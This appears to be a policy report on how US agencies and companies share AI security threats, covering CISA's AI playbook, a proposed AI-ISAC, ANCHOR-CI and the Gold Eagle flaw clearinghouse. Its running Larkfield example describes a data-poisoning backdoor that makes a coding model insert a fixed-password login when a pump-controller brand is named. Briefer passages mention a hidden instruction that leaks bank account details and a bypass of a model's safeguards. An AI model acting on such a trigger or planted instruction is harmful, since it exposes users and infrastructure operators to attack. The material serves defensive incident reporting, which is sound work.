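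## CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative and its AI playbook

In CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, companies and government agencies plan for cyberattacks and respond to them together. CISA founded it on August 5, 2021, using powers from that year's National Defense Authorization Act. It is an option for companies that would rather deal with a civilian agency than the NSA, although the NSA and the FBI also take part. The Collaborative puts a company's analysts in touch with officials and with analysts from rival firms, whereas Automated Indicator Sharing passes data between machines.

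CISA's *Changing the Cybersecurity Paradigm* (2022) lists joint planning first among the Collaborative's tasks, followed by combining information and issuing guidance. If attackers began exploiting a program that every AI developer uses, companies and agencies with a joint plan would already know who can see the attacks, who will write the fix and who will warn customers.

Membership is voluntary and does not affect a company's chances of winning federal contracts, according to CISA's *JCDC FAQs*. A developer that refused all military work could therefore join, though it would be ineligible for the Senate's proposed NSA pilot. By May 2024, the Collaborative had 321 partner organizations, with 12 critical infrastructure sectors directly represented, according to the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Optimizing CISA's Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024).

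Google, Microsoft and Amazon are members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped write its AI playbook, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats*. Axios did not specify whether Anthropic and OpenAI had joined as full members. Scale AI, which prepares training data for developers, also worked with the Collaborative and hosted one of its exercises.

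### The exercises of 2024

The Collaborative held two tabletop exercises on AI in 2024. Participants in these exercises talk through an invented emergency and decide what they would do, without touching real systems. Microsoft hosted the first in Northern Virginia in June. More than 50 government and industry experts worked through simulated attacks on systems that use AI, according to AppSec Adventures' *CISA and JCDC Conduct AI Cybersecurity Tabletop Exercise* (2025), a blog summary of a CISA announcement. Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer* (2024) reported that Lisa Einstein, who became CISA's first chief AI officer weeks later, helped run the exercise.

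Scale AI hosted the second exercise in San Francisco that autumn. It simulated an AI security incident aimed at the financial sector, where a bank and an AI developer may each see only part of an attack. For example, if a hidden instruction made a bank's AI assistant reveal account details, the developer might have a record of the instruction, but only the bank would know which customers had lost money.

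Public accounts include little about what went wrong in either exercise. The playbook is the best available guide to what participants found lacking, because CISA based much of it on their feedback. The meetings helped build trust. Eric Wenger of the networking company Cisco told Axios that companies could look officials "in the eye" and understand how they would use shared information.

### What CISA asks companies to report

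CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on January 14, 2025, six days before President Trump took office. It has one checklist for incidents and another for vulnerabilities. A shorter version for quick use combines them into one nine-part list.

Many of the questions would apply to any break-in, but some are specific to AI. CISA asks for the model's version, its architecture (how its parts fit together), the stage of its life cycle when the problem arose, and the outside systems it could reach. If someone attacked the model with a prompt, CISA also asks for the prompt and the response.

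CISA encourages members to share "early and often" and accepts incomplete reports. It also asks them to send trends, assessments and drafts of forthcoming publications when there is no emergency. Companies outside the Collaborative can also report by email.

### Poisoned training data, field by field

Suppose Larkfield is testing a new coding model before release. The model usually writes sound code, but when a request mentions a certain brand of water-pump controller, it adds a login that accepts a fixed password. Engineers trace this to 600 code samples that someone added to the training data in May, using a data-labeling contractor's stolen account. Planting material in training data to change how a model behaves is called data poisoning.

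Larkfield could fill in the checklist like this:

| Part of the checklist | Larkfield's answer |
|---|---|
| Description | A confirmed incident that Larkfield discovered itself; the information is not public |
| First detection | A pre-release test exposed the fixed password. The intruder got in through a contractor's account. Larkfield attaches the server address, upload times and hashes of the 600 files |
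| System and network vulnerabilities | One contractor account could change training data without a second person's approval |
| Affected AI systems | A coding model, with its version number, in training |
| Affected users | None yet; after release, probably water utilities and their software suppliers |
| Broader impacts | No sign that the intruder reached other systems or copied anything out; the contractor also works for other developers |
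| Mitigations | Larkfield closed the account, removed the files and is retraining from an earlier saved version |
| Attribution | Speculative: the server resembles one that a known state group used |
| Technical data | The prompt that triggers the fixed password, and the code the model wrote in response |

Another developer could use the hashes to find exact copies of the 600 files in its own training data, but not samples that the attacker had altered slightly for each target. The prompt would be more useful, because any developer could give it to its own model and look for the password without telling anyone what was in its training data.

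Larkfield would be reluctant to describe its architecture, which is valuable to rivals and has little to do with a stolen account, so it could leave that answer blank. It should also leave out the contractor's name, because other companies only need to know what kind of account the intruder used.

The 2015 Act probably covers the server address, the hashes and the way the intruder got around the storage system's controls. It probably doesn't cover a description of the architecture, because that describes Larkfield's product and not the threat. Coverage would be less certain if the attacker had posted the samples on a public website and waited for Larkfield to collect them, instead of breaking in. Larkfield could still argue that this was an unauthorized attempt to damage its model, but its own software would have brought the files in.

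The Act's liability shield also depends on the channel Larkfield uses to send the report. In the short version of the playbook, CISA gives the Collaborative's email address for reports but doesn't specify whether the shield covers reports sent there. Larkfield's lawyers would want to check this before the company sent the report.

### What CISA does with the report

CISA first decides how urgent a report is and who should handle it. Its analysts then check the information, combine it with what others have sent, remove identifying details and add context. They may also bring in other members. In Larkfield's case, they could ask a cloud company whether the intruder's server had contacted any other AI developers.

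The result might be a short warning: "An intruder used a data contractor's account to plant code samples in an AI developer's training data. Run the attached prompt on your coding models, and review contractor uploads since May." The warning leaves out Larkfield's name and the model's version. CISA would also have to decide whether to name the contractor's employer. The employer's other clients could check their data faster if CISA named it, but they might guess which developer had sent the report.

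CISA can send such a warning to companies, federal and state agencies, and foreign partners if the sender's Traffic Light Protocol label allows it. It can also notify victims, share ways to detect the attack, publish an advisory, or coordinate action against the attacker's servers. For the poisoned data, it would make sense to contact the contractor's other clients first, and then the maker of the pump controller if any affected model had already been released.

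The short version of the playbook sets no deadlines for these steps and does not commit CISA to telling the sender what it did with the report. Larkfield could answer all nine parts and never learn whether another developer had found the same files.

### Log4j and Ukraine

The Collaborative was four months old when researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, free software that records what a program is doing. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. Many companies didn't know they were using Log4j because it was built into so many other products, so defenders needed to exchange lists of affected products quickly.

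Partners could reach each other by phone or Slack when threats emerged, according to IT Brew's *How JCDC is building trust between public and private partners* (2022). The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee credited the Collaborative with "substantial value" in the Log4j response and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. People who briefed the committee said intelligence on Ukraine flowed both ways in near real time.

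This is good evidence that participants found the Collaborative useful in a crisis, but weaker evidence that companies were safer, because the committee relied on briefings rather than an audit. Its review did not measure how much sooner anyone fixed a system.

CISA's *JCDC Success Stories* lists faster updates to the agency's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting as one benefit of the Collaborative. Security teams can use the catalog to decide which flaws to fix first, so faster updates help even teams that have never heard of the Collaborative.

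### Members' complaints

Early critics mostly wanted the Collaborative to do more. Insurance Journal's *Cybersecurity Groups Push US to Boost Collaboration on Hacks* (2022) reported that industry groups called in June 2022 for it to grow and increase its "reach and impact". An official at the Department of Veterans Affairs called it promising but "still in its infancy", according to MeriTalk.

By 2024, the Collaborative had more than 300 members. Some told Politico that February that it was mismanaged, acted slowly on tips and had too few technical experts, according to The Record's *CISA advisors urge changes to JCDC's goals, operations, membership criteria*. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, an analyst at the member company SentinelOne, said it had "been dead for a while now". A repost of Politico's article, *Washington recruited private hackers for help*, quotes Marc Rogers, the founder of a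 nonprofit cyber defense group, on a "huge chilling effect". Conservatives had accused CISA of censorship over its work against election disinformation, and members feared they would be attacked too, although the Collaborative played no part in moderating online content.

The complaint about tips resembles the common objection that companies share information with the government and get none back. A company that sends a tip and hears nothing back can't tell whether officials ignored it or are acting on it in secret. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, partly accepted the criticism, saying the government needed to be responsive and transparent and to add value in every interaction, "which has not always been the case".

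The exchange over Ukraine shows that information could flow both ways. In an emergency, companies and agencies have the same immediate task, which may be why the Collaborative earned more praise for its crisis work than for its routine work.

Some members were also unclear about the Collaborative's purpose. The advisory committee recommended that it focus on active and potential incidents rather than policy, publish within 60 days its criteria for joining and remaining a member, and keep a roster of who could help with what. In October 2024, Easterly (2024) accepted all three in *Formal Response to Recommendations Provided on June 5, 2024*. She reported new channels for urgent incidents and a monthly dashboard for members, and planned smaller groups within the Collaborative, including one for AI. An AI group could have spared Larkfield from sorting through discussions about pipelines and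 hospitals.

Some critics wanted Congress to go further, including Jiwon Ma (2024), an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Ma argued for a body in which CISA and the NSA would combine classified and unclassified data for members. This body could add the context that indicators often lack, but the NSA would still have to agree to release it.

### After the staff cuts

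CISA had about 3,400 federal employees when it published the playbook. By May 2026, it had lost roughly a third of its workforce, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Those who left included many of its AI security experts.

The Collaborative lost much of its support staff even faster. It had few federal employees and relied on contractors to write memos, arrange meetings and manage its relations with other agencies. In July 2025, a contract with the consulting firm ICF expired before the Department of Homeland Security renewed it. The number of ICF contractors fell from more than 100 to 10, a person familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive. Temporary funding could keep those ten only until the end of September, though CISA was seeking a one-year extension. With so few people, a report like Larkfield's could arrive safely but the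 call to the cloud company could be delayed.

Some evidence suggests the cuts affected sharing. An industry source told Axios that companies found it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with, and that CISA's employees seemed less free to work with them. At a House hearing in April 2026, experts and lawmakers warned that the losses had hindered the agency's work with the private sector, according to PYMNTS's *Cyber Experts Say DHS Funding Cuts Have Stalled Security*. These accounts are plausible, but none includes figures from before and after the cuts on how many reports CISA received or how quickly it answered them. Some experts also doubted that CISA had protected infrastructure well even when fully staffed.

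The leaders who created the AI program have left CISA. Easterly left in January 2025 and Einstein later that year, and CISA had not replaced Einstein by May 2026. Nick Andersen was still acting director in November 2026, when *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026) described his goals for the new fiscal year. Clayton Romans was the Collaborative's associate director in June 2024, but it is unclear who runs it now or whether anyone leads its AI group.

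These departures matter because the trust Wenger described was partly between individuals, and a new official would have to get to know the people who fill in the checklist. Some relationships may survive. Alex Levinson, Scale AI's head of security, told Axios in January 2025 that his company would keep sharing intelligence with its partners even if the government dismantled the program.

In June 2026, Andersen told a conference that CISA would help developers secure their models and insisted that the agency was ready to do so, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He had also told his staff that CISA planned to hire more than 300 people. In October, CISA and other agencies issued voluntary security guidance for frontier developers (Johnson, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, 2026). CISA has also taken part in talks on an AI-ISAC (Nextgov, *AI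 info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026).

CISA is less central than it was. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA did not get early access to Anthropic's Mythos model when other agencies did, and that it was missing from public discussions of the White House's AI task force.

There is no public evidence that any company has used the playbook to report an AI incident. Companies may have done so privately, since they seldom publicize such reports and CISA removes their names. There is also no public evidence that CISA has revised the playbook, although it promised periodic updates. CISA still listed the playbook on its website in October 2025, when the 2015 Act's protections for new reports had lapsed.

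## The proposed AI information sharing and analysis center

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 recommended a new information sharing and analysis center for AI security, the AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Department of Homeland Security would create and run it with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The center would share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure sectors.

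The proposed center would be the first ISAC to serve a technology instead of a sector, as Cybersecurity Dive noted. Members of a sector's ISAC tend to run similar equipment and face similar attackers. Members of an AI ISAC might have only the technology in common. Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot to summarize patient records, a pipeline company uses a model to predict leaks, and the same AI company trained both models. If someone planted a flaw in that company's training data, the health ISAC and the oil and gas ISAC might each get one odd report, and nobody would connect the two.

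The plan left unclear who would belong to the center. Its recommendation comes in a passage about helping infrastructure operators protect the AI systems they have adopted. If the center is meant for those operators, hospitals and pipeline companies would be the members, and AI developers would mostly supply warnings. But Cybersecurity Dive expected the center to help AI companies exchange information and brief the government, which would make developers the main members.

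### Progress since 2025

On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters that the AI-ISAC was "a pre-decisional memo right now that's working its way through", according to Nextgov. That meant officials were still comparing options. Andersen gave no date and said the government wanted the right balance between its own leadership and industry's.

He also did not want the government to set up a body parallel to industry's efforts, according to CyberScoop's *What's next for DHS's forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel*. He feared that companies might later form "a separate, parallel group" if the government got the center wrong. In either case, Larkfield would have to decide which center to call about an intruder, and each center would see only some of the attacks.

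Private groups have launched or proposed their own sharing efforts without waiting for the government. One launched an AI-ISAC in October 2025, which has the same name as the government's proposed center but is a different organization. It promised round-the-clock security intelligence in a press release, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group linked to the chipmaker Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026). The alliance had more than 120 members by then (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026).

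In July 2026, with no AI-ISAC yet in place, the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share software flaws that AI had found, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The next section covers this group, called Gold Eagle. An AI-ISAC could have collected reports of AI-powered attacks. In November, a federal task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to make such reports, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

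By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the AI-ISAC had opened, and Andersen's remarks from February remained the fullest official account of it. CISA's strategic plan, published in October, mentions AI only briefly, according to *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026). President Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, to direct the agency, and the Senate scheduled his confirmation hearing for November 19, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). If confirmed, LoSapio could revive the memo or decide that Gold Eagle and the private groups have made the center unnecessary.

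### Who could join

A center for frontier developers alone might have fewer than ten members, who could discuss threats that hardly concern other organizations, such as water utilities. For example, if one developer rejected a job applicant after discovering that his references didn't exist, the center's analysts could compare his phone number and photograph with reports from other developers and find that one of them was about to interview him.

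The applicant hasn't attacked a computer, so the 2015 Act probably wouldn't protect Larkfield in this exchange, and rivals that swap information about job applicants could face antitrust or employment claims. The center could reduce the risk by accepting only evidence of fraud, not opinions about candidates.

A center for everyone who uses AI could have thousands of members and would notice more problems. A hospital might be the first to see that an AI assistant is sending patient files to a stranger. But developers would share less with such a large group, which would include some of their own customers. The center could hold separate meetings for developers and write a second version of each warning for everyone else. Larkfield could mark its full report RED under the Traffic Light Protocol, then approve a GREEN version that told hospitals which setting to change.

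Deciding whether to admit foreign developers would be harder. A French company such as Mistral may face the same spies as Larkfield, and its reports would be useful, but American agencies would probably share less information with a center that had foreign members. Admitting Chinese developers could mean sending warnings to companies that US agencies accuse of distilling American models.

Open-weight developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can run a copy. They can't see what people type into those copies or close a spy's account, so they would have less misuse to report. They still need early warnings. If Larkfield finds 600 planted code samples in its training data, another developer may have collected the same files. A company that runs its own model can replace it after release, but an open-weight developer can't recall downloaded copies.

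### Who runs it and who pays

If DHS ran the center, its analysts would work alongside officials who can ask the NSA for a tear line, a version of an intelligence report with the most sensitive details removed. But companies might share less because their reports would go straight to the government. A center run by its members, as most ISACs are, can withhold a member's confidential information from officials, but it depends on agencies for intelligence.

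Government control would also require a capable agency. Each critical infrastructure sector has a federal agency assigned to work with it, but AI has none. Having one would not guarantee good results. CSC 2.0 (2023), a project that continued the work of a congressional cybersecurity commission, found that incremental reforms were not improving these agencies' performance enough.

An AI-ISAC that depended on a CISA grant could lose it suddenly, as the Multi-State ISAC lost its CISA funding in September 2025. CISA had for years helped pay for the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments and belongs to the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. When that support ended, the ISAC turned to paid membership. State and local governments now bear more responsibility for their own defenses, although many have fewer than five security employees, according to SC Media's *Center for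 Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026).

The financial industry's center charges dues that rise with a member's size. Frontier developers could easily afford similar dues. If 20 analysts and their equipment cost $6 million a year, six developers would owe $1 million each, and these companies spend billions on computing. A center for everyone who uses AI would need lower rates or a subsidy for small utilities, and the developers paying most of the cost might expect to choose what its analysts worked on.

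Dues would not solve free-riding, because a company can pay, read every warning and never report anything. Reporting takes up its lawyers' time and may embarrass it, while most of the benefit goes to other members. Automated Indicator Sharing came to depend on a single company for most of its items. A six-member center has an advantage, because everyone would notice if one member reported nothing.

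The center could require every member to answer each query, even if only to say that it found nothing. It could also withhold its best reports from members that never contribute, but this is risky because if a spy then stole one of those members' model weights, the other members would have to compete with whoever received them.

Evidence from similar efforts doesn't show which design works best. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes mixed assessments of partnerships that include ISACs. Some government initiatives drew little interest, while others seem to have helped build active communities. An earlier edition (Humphreys, 2019) found that CISA and its predecessors had no reliable data on how effective public-private partnerships were.

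### The advisory council that met in private

The loss of another forum, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), is better evidence of what makes companies willing to talk. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires groups that advise federal agencies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and keep public records. Power companies could hardly discuss their weak points in meetings an attacker could attend. DHS therefore created CIPAC in March 2006, and it was exempt from that law from the start, according to DHS's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024).

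Under DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022), companies in each sector organized and ran their own council, which met with a matching council of officials. The two councils agreed on advice for the government and exchanged threat information, sometimes at a classified level among members with clearances. CISA had to approve each meeting. The meetings were normally closed, but the councils had to publish their membership lists.

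The privacy was limited because the exemption did not cover freedom-of-information requests, as a former CISA employee pointed out in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*. AI developers had no sector of their own, so Larkfield would have needed a place on another sector's council, probably the one for information technology.

DHS ended CIPAC in March 2025, citing an executive order on reducing the federal bureaucracy. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) also abolished the department's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, a forum whose members had included the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic.

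That month, energy trade groups asked the secretaries of homeland security and energy for an alternative that would preserve the exemption, in a letter published by GPA Midstream (2025). The oil and natural gas sector stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government until DHS restored legal protections, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026).

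This evidence is unusually direct, because a specific group stopped sharing specific information after losing a specific protection. But the 2015 Act lapsed twice during the same period, which gave companies another reason to be careful, and industry groups lobbying for a replacement had an interest in showing that the loss did harm. Nobody has published a count of the warnings that went unshared.

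### ANCHOR-CI

On July 1, 2026, DHS replaced CIPAC with ANCHOR-CI, short for Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure. Its councils will give companies and officials a place for "reviewing the current threat environment" and "discussing potential vulnerabilities", according to the department's notice, as quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*.

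| | CIPAC | ANCHOR-CI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March 2006 to March 2025 | From July 2026, in renewable two-year terms |
| Types of council | Sector and cross-sector | Sector, cross-sector, industry and regional |
| Who chooses the companies | Each sector's own council | CISA's director has the final decision |
| Meetings | Normally closed | Closed, though CISA must post agendas |

Andersen had complained that the original CIPAC had no explicit focus on cybersecurity and no room for groups on particular topics. His criticism fits the council's early years better than its last ones, because the 2022 charter refers to cybersecurity throughout and allows temporary working groups on urgent threats.

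Reports disagree about whether ANCHOR-CI protects companies as well as CIPAC did. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) wrote that it keeps the old legal protections. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* criticizes it for dropping liability protections. They may be using "protection" in different senses. DHS exempted both bodies from the advisory committee law, so private meetings have returned, but ANCHOR-CI's charter, unlike a statute, can't block customers' lawsuits.

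Companies may still have believed that CIPAC shielded them, which would have affected what they said. Adrienne Lotto of the American Public Power Association told Congress in January 2026 that CIPAC's liability protections were critical to open dialogue, CyberScoop reported. An AI-ISAC should therefore tell members exactly which laws protect each kind of report. Otherwise, a developer might overestimate its protection and stop sharing when its lawyers discover the mistake.

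CISA's control over membership could be another problem. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, told CyberScoop that the agency needed consistent procedures so that membership would not depend on an administration's favor. Such procedures would matter to developers that have criticized or quarreled with the government, as Anthropic has. FDD saw an advantage in the change, because CISA could bring people together quickly without waiting for an industry to agree.

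An ANCHOR-CI council on AI threats could give developers a regular meeting with officials, but it wouldn't replace an AI-ISAC. According to *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026), the Rural Health Information Hub's summary of the notice, the councils provide advice and recommendations. A council could recommend how companies should handle poisoned training data, whereas an ISAC's analysts would send out the hashes of the poisoned files the night Larkfield found them.

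### The case for existing centers

The information technology industry's information sharing and analysis center (IT-ISAC) opposes creating a separate center for AI. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created a separate ISAC for phishing. According to IT-ISAC, the existing centers already discuss AI threats, know what their members need and have trusted ways to exchange sensitive information with the government. It says agencies can send intelligence about AI threats to those centers today.

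IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, because a new center could compete for its members and their dues. Its argument is still persuasive for attacks that merely use AI. A bank that receives a convincing fake video of its chief executive needs help from people who understand bank fraud, and the financial sector's center has them.

The argument is weaker when the AI company is the victim. Someone who steals Larkfield's weights or plants samples in its training data isn't using AI as a tool, and most members of an existing center would have no similar system to check. IT-ISAC is right that agencies could share more without a new organization, but classification would often hinder sharing with any center, new or existing.

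A developers' group inside an existing center could combine the two approaches. Visner (2026) told a House subcommittee that the Space ISAC has a group defining the security problems of systems that operate between the Earth and the Moon. Few such systems exist yet, so the group's work suggests that an established center can prepare for a new technology without founding another organization. A group for frontier developers at IT-ISAC could use the center's existing staff and rules, as long as developers could keep their reports from the wider membership.

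Developers already work with existing centers in other ways. In September 2026, the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and the Multi-State ISAC to help state and local governments defend themselves. Participants will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses and decide which to fix first. The pilot may build useful relationships, but it is meant to give governments a tool and won't test whether OpenAI would tell an ISAC about an intruder in its own network.

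### An AI threat fusion center

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes the most ambitious alternative, an AI Threat Fusion Center where companies and intelligence agencies would combine classified and company information. The center would handle secrets that an ordinary ISAC could not. Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI and a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, would start with biological threats, then expand. ISACs would continue to handle cyber incidents.

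Hersman's argument draws on a dispute in June 2026. The government forced Anthropic to take down its Mythos 5 model and a version with more safeguards, Fable 5, after someone found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic considered the weakness narrow. It restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman calls this a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules as they went along, without an agreed set of facts.

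Suppose Larkfield notices a customer asking unusually detailed questions about handling a dangerous virus. The customer could be a vaccine researcher. An intelligence agency might know that a foreign weapons program has recently tried to buy equipment for the same kind of work. At the fusion center, a cleared Larkfield employee and a government analyst could compare what they know. Larkfield might then adjust its filters to catch similar questions, without telling most of its engineers why.

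Companies would give the center suspicious patterns, high-risk prompts and answers, and findings about their models' capabilities, but withhold identifiable user logs and proprietary information. Hersman wants firewalls against using the shared data for punitive regulation or law enforcement, and would keep the center out of foreign intelligence collection. To reduce antitrust risk, the center's staff would pool anonymized data so that rivals would not exchange it directly.

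The limits of the firewall around law enforcement need to be clearer. It makes sense to stop prosecutors from using Larkfield's report against Larkfield, but it would be dangerous to keep the FBI from investigating a customer who was trying to build a weapon. The center would also need a lawful way to identify that customer, since Larkfield would have left his name out of its report.

Hersman points to another obstacle that the 2015 Act doesn't remove, which is that export-control and nonproliferation laws restrict sharing information that could help someone build a weapon. A developer that discovers its model can supply such information could face civil or criminal penalties for sharing the finding improperly, so keeping quiet may be safer for the developer. A formal center could specify who may receive these findings, though Congress might also have to change the law.

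The fusion center would need secure rooms, classified computers and cleared staff. Hersman accepts that only a small group, limited to US citizens, could see the most sensitive material, and that others would rely on tear lines.

Hersman would also have the center run classified tests of frontier models, which could discourage companies from being candid. If Larkfield admitted that a model was unexpectedly good at biology, it would be telling the organization that evaluates the model. She proposes that companies and agencies govern the center together, which might reassure Larkfield but would give developers influence over a body that tests their products. Separating the staff who run the tests from those who receive companies' reports would help with both problems.

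### Sharing among the developers themselves

Frontier developers already have their own information-sharing arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses, such as ways around a model's safeguards; threats, such as attempts to break in or manipulate a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

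The agreement covers much of what a developers-only AI-ISAC would handle, and its third category includes test results that CISA's channels were not built to receive. The members also know each other's technology, so if OpenAI reported a prompt that defeated its safeguards, Anthropic's engineers could try it on their own models the same day. However, the 2015 Act's antitrust exemption might not cover findings about dangerous capabilities.

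The Forum's main weakness is its limited connection to outside organizations. xAI and the Chinese open-weight developers were not among the companies that founded it or joined in 2024. Hospitals and utilities are not members, so they depend on members to warn them. The Forum also cannot intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages, so it could miss an attack that none of its members had noticed.

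RAND's model of self-regulation with intelligence sharing would address that last gap. Developers would remain responsible for their own security, and the government would tell them what it knows about the threats. The model could begin sooner than a fusion center, using the five-step exchange and the lead agency that Mitch and colleagues describe. But it relies on developers to act on what they learn. If the NSA warned Larkfield about Corvane's account and Larkfield put off checking it until after a product launch, nobody could make it check sooner.

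The Forum could represent the companies in this exchange, with a lead agency sending tear lines to its members and collecting their replies. Developers outside the Forum would need to receive the same warnings directly, or the government would be rewarding companies for joining a private organization. This arrangement would not require DHS to finish its memo, but the NSA would still have to release useful intelligence.

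## Gold Eagle, the government clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI

Gold Eagle is a federal clearinghouse for software flaws, particularly those that AI models find. It takes in reports, checks them and coordinates repairs. The White House announced it in July 2026.

### Why the government wanted a clearinghouse

A skilled person may need weeks to find one serious flaw in a large program, but a frontier model can search many programs at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and others have released models that find flaws in large numbers, and officials worried that attackers would use such models against banks, hospitals and energy networks, according to Claims Journal. A senior White House official called the growth in discoveries a "step function change", according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

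Repairs have not sped up as much as the discovery of flaws. A model may draft a fix in minutes, but someone who knows the program must check that the fix doesn't break anything else, and every user must then install it. Hadas Gold of CNN reported that some AI companies delayed the wide release of their best models so that key partners could patch first. Those delays protect only the chosen partners, and only until another developer's model finds the same flaws.

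### What the executive order requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. In section 2(d), he gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators that chose to take part. The secretary had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The order, as published in the Federal Register, gives the clearinghouse three kinds of work:

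- It coordinates scanning. If Larkfield, Google and OpenAI all plan to search the same email program, the clearinghouse can steer two of them to other software.
- It finds flaws and validates them. Models sometimes report flaws that don't exist, so an engineer has to confirm each one before asking anybody to fix it.
- It decides which repairs are most urgent and coordinates the distribution of patches.

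Section 2(d) provides no money and no power to require companies to report or repair anything. Trump also gave no reason for putting the Treasury in charge. The department knows the banks well, but hospitals and water utilities are more used to dealing with CISA on cybersecurity.

The order also requires CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. The White House budget office must check whether existing grants could support people developing AI that detects flaws. The attorney general must prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers.

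According to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an alert from the law firm K&L Gates, the classified tests of frontier models are a separate program that the Gold Eagle announcement does not affect. Larkfield could therefore report flaws to the clearinghouse without submitting its model for testing.

### The launch

The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on July 14, twelve days after the order's deadline, and said it was already receiving and ranking flaws. The statement named the Treasury, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, but no companies. It referred only to "open-source software partners" and infrastructure companies. Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, said that developers of open-source AI models were also taking part, but didn't name them.

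Anthropic had committed to joining the clearinghouse and to giving officials early access to its threat intelligence reports, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). A senior official told reporters that Gold Eagle would use closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws. Weeks earlier, the administration had forced Anthropic to take its Mythos models offline over security worries, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

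Reports arrive through a platform from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, identifies it as VINCE, the main tool that CISA's existing program uses to disclose flaws, so at least part of Gold Eagle builds on a system that CISA already had. Officials presented the platform as new, and press accounts of their call spell its name VINTS.

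### From Larkfield's model to a hospital

Suppose Larkfield's unreleased model finds a flaw in a free software library that opens medical scans. An attacker who sends a hospital a specially made scan could take over the computer that displays it. Two volunteers maintain the library. A medical software company has built it into a scan viewer that a rural hospital uses every day.

| Step | How it can stall | How it can leak |
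|---|---|---|
| Larkfield confirms the flaw and writes a demonstration | The model has reported 400 other suspected flaws, and engineers must check them all | An intruder or a disloyal employee copies the findings |
| Larkfield reports the flaw to Gold Eagle | Its lawyers worry about liability | An attacker steals the clearinghouse's stored reports |
| Government and industry engineers validate and rank the flaw | Reports arrive faster than the engineers can check them | Each expert they consult is one more person who knows |
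| The volunteers write a fix | Both have full-time jobs and other reports to deal with | The change to the public code shows attackers where the flaw was |
| The software company updates its viewer | It may not know that the viewer contains the library | Its release notes describe the problem |
| The hospital installs the update | Its only technician can't take the viewer offline during the day | Attackers search for hospitals that haven't updated |

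Suppose the first three steps together take ten days, the volunteers another ten, the software company 30 and the hospital 25. If Gold Eagle cut the first three steps to one day, the hospital would be safe after 66 days instead of 75. *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that analysts were therefore asking whether the clearinghouse could get flaws fixed, rather than whether it could find more.

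Gold Eagle can't order anyone to install a patch. CISA recently set patching deadlines ranging from three days for high-risk flaws to 60 days for less urgent ones, but its directives bind civilian federal agencies, not private hospitals.

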